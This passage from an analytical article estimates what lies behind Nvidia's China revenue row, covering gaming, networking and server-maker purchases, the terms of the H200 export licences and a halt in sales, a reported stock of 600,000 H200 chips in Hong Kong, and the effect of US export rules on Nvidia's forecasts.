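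The growth since April also suggests that the row contained a good deal of other data centre equipment. It rose by $3.3 billion, while worldwide revenue outside data centres rose by only $0.8 billion. Even if Chinese customers accounted for all of that $0.8 billion, and Hopper shipments had risen from zero to $0.9 billion, $1.6 billion of the row's growth would remain unexplained. The calculation fails only if Chinese buyers took cards that would otherwise have gone to other countries. This may have happened to some extent, since Nvidia reported strong sales of workstations and weak sales of consumer PCs.

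Networking equipment probably accounted for part of the remainder. If networking made up 16% of data centre revenue, as it did in fiscal 2026, Nvidia sold about $14.4 billion of it worldwide. Chinese companies would have had to buy 17–30% of that to account for the whole remainder, although they provided only 8% of Nvidia's total revenue. Most customers buy Nvidia's networking equipment to connect Nvidia's chips, and Chinese companies could buy few of those chips.

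Chinese internet companies may also have equipped data centres abroad. Anything they bought directly for those sites would count in the China row, but they need a licence to buy powerful chips even for use abroad. Without one, they could buy networking equipment or weaker cards, but they would have to rent Blackwell chips from someone else, which would add nothing to the row.

Chinese server makers that resell outside China are more likely to have bought advanced chips in large quantities. The licence rule covers exports, which do not include deliveries to Chinese-owned plants inside the United States. Megaspeed's orders from Aivres alone were worth $2.5 billion, and the chips in them would count towards the China row if Nvidia treats Aivres as Chinese. Nvidia has not disclosed whether it does, or how much it sells to Chinese-owned server makers.

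The most likely mix for the China row is therefore about half gaming and workstation products, with networking equipment and servers for other countries making up most of the rest. No published breakdown confirms this.

### The jump in the Taiwan row

The July quarter also included a much larger shift that had little to do with China. The April-quarter figures below are Nvidia's half-year totals minus its July-quarter figures.

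| Headquarters of the customer | Quarter to 26 April 2026 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $63.8 billion | $60.1 billion | −$3.7 billion |
| Taiwan | $12.0 billion | $27.0 billion | +$15.0 billion |
| China (including Hong Kong) | $4.6 billion | $7.9 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Other | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion | 0 |
| Total | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | +$14.6 billion |

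Taiwan's own data centres are very unlikely to have more than doubled their demand for Nvidia chips in three months, and Nvidia's figures on its largest customers suggest another explanation. Over the half-year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or at least $22 billion each. Only one customer reached 10% in the July quarter, so the other two each bought less than $9.6 billion in that quarter and must each have bought at least $12.6 billion in the April quarter. That is more than the whole Taiwan row, so both have their head offices in the United States.

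Together, those two American customers, which Nvidia does not name, cut their direct purchases by at least $9.5 billion in one quarter. They may be cloud companies that began buying through Taiwanese server makers, or American server makers that lost orders to Taiwanese rivals. A real fall in American demand is less likely, since Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies, most of them American, rose 13% to $48.7 billion.

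A change of supplier can move billions of dollars between rows of Nvidia's regional revenue table even when the same users receive the same chips. Customers outside the United States accounted for 22% of revenue in April and 38% in July, but that increase is not evidence that foreign use of Nvidia's chips grew by a similar amount.

The China row could also grow without any change in what Chinese users received. If a Chinese server maker won a $2 billion order that a Taiwanese company would otherwise have filled, the row would gain $2 billion. Conversely, sales to Chinese customers could appear in the Taiwan row. In fiscal 2026, 24% of that row was for end customers outside the United States and Europe. If the share was the same in the July quarter, that was up to $6.5 billion, and some of those customers may have been Chinese.

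### The terms of the H200 licences

The H200 licences followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025. The US government began reviewing applications one by one in January and granting licences in February. By May it had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

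A legal sale had to go through several steps:

1. Nvidia obtained a US licence for a specific customer in China.
2. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the chips.
3. Nvidia brought them into the United States for inspection, and paid a 25% tariff on the way in.
4. The customer obtained approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, which decided on each purchase separately.
5. Nvidia shipped the chips to Hong Kong or the mainland.

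The tariff gave the US government a share of the proceeds. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. An H200 that sells for $30,000 at Nvidia's usual 75% gross margin costs the company $7,500. If the value declared to customs equals the selling price, the tariff adds another $7,500 and cuts the margin to 50%. Nvidia books tariffs as a cost, so they do not distort a chip count based on revenue.

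Beijing set a tighter limit on H200s than Washington did. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running finished models. The Financial Times put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That would allow ten companies up to a million chips in total.

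Nvidia booked a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of the fiscal year for H200 stock and supplier commitments it no longer expected to need. Like the H20 charge, this one is measured at Nvidia's cost rather than at selling prices. At $30,000 a chip and a 75% margin, it would cover the cost of about 53,000 H200s. After the charge, Nvidia made what it called "a fraction of the allowed shipments", which accounted for the sales of under $0.9 billion in the July quarter.

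### $2.4 billion, then a halt

Sales rose in the next quarter. Kress said on the 17 November earnings call that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data centre products to China in the three months to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne reported that Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

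The $2.4 billion was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter. As of 5 December, Nvidia had not filed its delayed 10-Q, so the China row for that quarter was not yet public. If Chinese customers bought the licensed chips directly, and their other purchases stayed at July's level, the row should be about $9–10 billion. It could be lower if Taiwanese or American server makers bought the chips and sold finished servers to China.

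As with the H20, dividing the $2.4 billion by the price per chip gives the number of chips. Nvidia has not published an H200 price for China, so the table uses a round $30,000 and three other prices. The last column shows the value of 600,000 chips at each price, for comparison with the reported stock in Hong Kong.

| Price per H200 | Basis | Chips for $2.4 billion | Value of 600,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
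| $25,000 | Epoch AI's average for Hopper chips outside China | 96,000 | $15 billion |
| $30,000 | Round figure | 80,000 | $18 billion |
| About $37,000 | One eighth of a mainland server price in late 2025 | 65,000 | $22 billion |
| Over $60,000 | A Chinese university's purchase, October 2026 | Under 40,000 | Over $36 billion |

The last two prices include costs or markups that Nvidia never received, so the chip counts beside them are too low. The late 2025 figure is based on a source's statement to Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The university paid 437,350 yuan for each of two cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). These prices show how scarce the chips were on the mainland.

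Reported deliveries are consistent with a total of roughly 80,000 H200s. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in recent weeks. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about that many. At $30,000 a chip, eight deliveries of that size would account for the whole $2.4 billion.

This was a large sale in computing power. By arithmetic speed, 80,000 H200s equal 80,000 H100s, compared with 144,000 for all the H20s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. H200 sales in a single quarter therefore supplied more than half as much training compute as a full year of H20s. By memory bandwidth, where an H200 is worth about 1.4 H100s, they supplied only a tenth as much as the H20s.

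### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. It attributed the number to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions, and the report did not identify the owner of the chips.

At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stock would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the July and October quarters together came to less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 110,000 chips at that price. For those sales to include all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to sell them for about $5,500 each, which is probably less than they cost to make. The whole China row for the six months to July, covering all products, was only $12.4 billion.

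The location does not explain the difference. US export rules and Nvidia's table both treat Hong Kong as part of China. A sale to a Chinese company that stores its chips in Hong Kong would therefore count in the China row.

The most promising explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. Tom's Hardware mentioned reports in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Nvidia books no revenue on goods it has not sold. At $7,500 each, 500,000 chips would have cost it about $3.8 billion, which could easily have been part of its $31.6 billion in total inventories at the end of July. The $0.4 billion charge would then have covered only about a tenth of the stock. That is also possible, because Nvidia can sell H200s in other countries, which it mostly could not do with the H20.

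The licence terms count against this explanation. Nvidia would have had to take the chips through the United States first to get them to Hong Kong legally, and the tariff on $18 billion of chips would be as much as $4.5 billion. Nvidia would be unlikely to pay that on unsold stock while Beijing was blocking most of the sales. The August report also did not say the 500,000 chips were in Hong Kong.

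Nvidia may instead have shipped chips to licensed customers on terms that let them refuse or return the goods if Beijing withheld approval, which would avoid part of this problem. Nvidia could not book such shipments as revenue until the customers had accepted them, but it would at least have had orders when it paid the tariff. This arrangement would also fit Beijing's reported instruction to keep most of each company's allowance in Hong Kong. Nobody has published the contracts, however. Nvidia also described its shipments as a fraction of what the licences allowed, which suggests that it had sent few chips by late August.

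Resellers could have bought some of the chips in other countries and brought them into China without a licence. Nvidia would have booked that revenue earlier, in its direct customer's row. But Reuters' sources described only small quantities moving through intermediaries, and 600,000 chips would be more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling in 2025.

The count may also be wrong, because sources could have confused chips in storage with chips that customers had ordered or that US licences allowed. The Financial Times' account suggested that Hong Kong lacked the electricity to run the chips. They could still be stored there, but the city is a poor place to send so many without a firm prospect of moving them on.

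No published source reconciles the two figures, but the delayed 10-Q could narrow the possibilities. A China row of $20 billion or more would suggest that Chinese customers had bought the chips, while a row of about $10 billion with a large new H200 charge would suggest that Nvidia had been unable to sell them. Until the 10-Q is published, estimates of the computing power available in China should exclude the 600,000 chips, because chips in a warehouse are not in use.

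### Forecasts that assume nothing from China

Nvidia's forecasts for the July, October and January quarters of fiscal 2027 all assumed no data centre compute revenue from China. The results show how little the assumption rules out:

| Quarter | Forecast for data centre compute from China | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To July 2026 | None | Under $0.9 billion of Hopper; China row of $7.9 billion |
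| To October 2026 | None | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper; China row not yet published |
| To January 2027 | None | – |

Nvidia forecast total revenue of $108.0 billion for the October quarter, plus or minus 2%, and reported $115.8 billion. The licensed Hopper sales account for $2.4 billion of the $7.8 billion difference, so leaving China out made the forecast too low by about 2%. A company has good reason to leave out sales that either of two governments can stop, because investors punish a missed forecast more than they reward a cautious one.

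The assumption covers only one category, so it leaves room for gaming cards, workstations and networking equipment. It evidently also allows for some purchases by Chinese-owned server makers, if they accounted for as much of the July row as the estimates above suggest. Nvidia does not define "from China" in its forecasts, and the phrase may refer to where the chips will run.

Kress's remark in November was stronger evidence because she described what Nvidia was doing, not just what it had left out of a forecast. If Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips and does not resume, new revenue from them should be close to zero in the January quarter, though the China row could still be large.

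Sales of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics card could make the China row larger. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that the three companies had ordered more than three million of the cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 a card, close to the price of an H20. The card is less powerful than the H200 and complies with the export rules.

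Most of those orders will not become revenue soon. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of them, or $1.8–3.5 billion. A later report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could supply at about 1%, or $0.7 billion. Neither report attributed the shortfall to weak Chinese demand, so the orders are better evidence of that demand than of future deliveries.

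It is also unclear where Nvidia would report the cards. Its Graphics segment, which consists of gaming and workstation products, brought in $7.9 billion in the July quarter, $0.7 billion more than Edge Computing, which covers those products and products for cars. So Nvidia must have counted at least $0.7 billion of graphics products as data centre revenue. If Nvidia treats the RTX PRO 5500 as a workstation card, it could sell billions of dollars' worth to Chinese AI companies without contradicting a forecast of no data centre compute revenue from China.

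### The November rule on foreign data centres

In November 2026 the US government began to require licences for some data centres outside China that serve Chinese customers. The rule targets the kind of remote use seen in Megaspeed's contracts. Nvidia had warned in its July report that a broader measure before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, could prohibit companies from providing cloud services to any business whose ultimate parent is in China. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the November earnings call, listed new US export rules among the main uncertainties for Nvidia.

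Nvidia records most of its sales for such data centres under "Other", Taiwan or the United States, as it did with Megaspeed's purchases, so most of the revenue at risk does not appear in the China row.

The July figures give a rough sense of scale. "Other" came to $1.3 billion, and at the fiscal 2026 rate, up to $6.5 billion of the Taiwan row was for end customers outside the United States and Europe. Together they come to up to $7.8 billion a quarter, or 8% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of this probably had nothing to do with Chinese users, since it includes customers in places such as Japan and the Gulf states. But it leaves out servers from American manufacturers, which supplied much of Megaspeed's hardware. Apex's advance payments of about $4.2 billion give a firmer minimum for the size of the business.

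Nvidia may keep some of the revenue that the rule affects, because while chips are scarce it can sell them to other customers, as it did after the 2023 restrictions. Its total revenue may hardly change. The rule could even raise the China row, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent Blackwell chips abroad have more reason to buy whatever Nvidia is still allowed to sell them directly, such as the RTX PRO 5500. The row would then grow even though Chinese companies had less computing power available.
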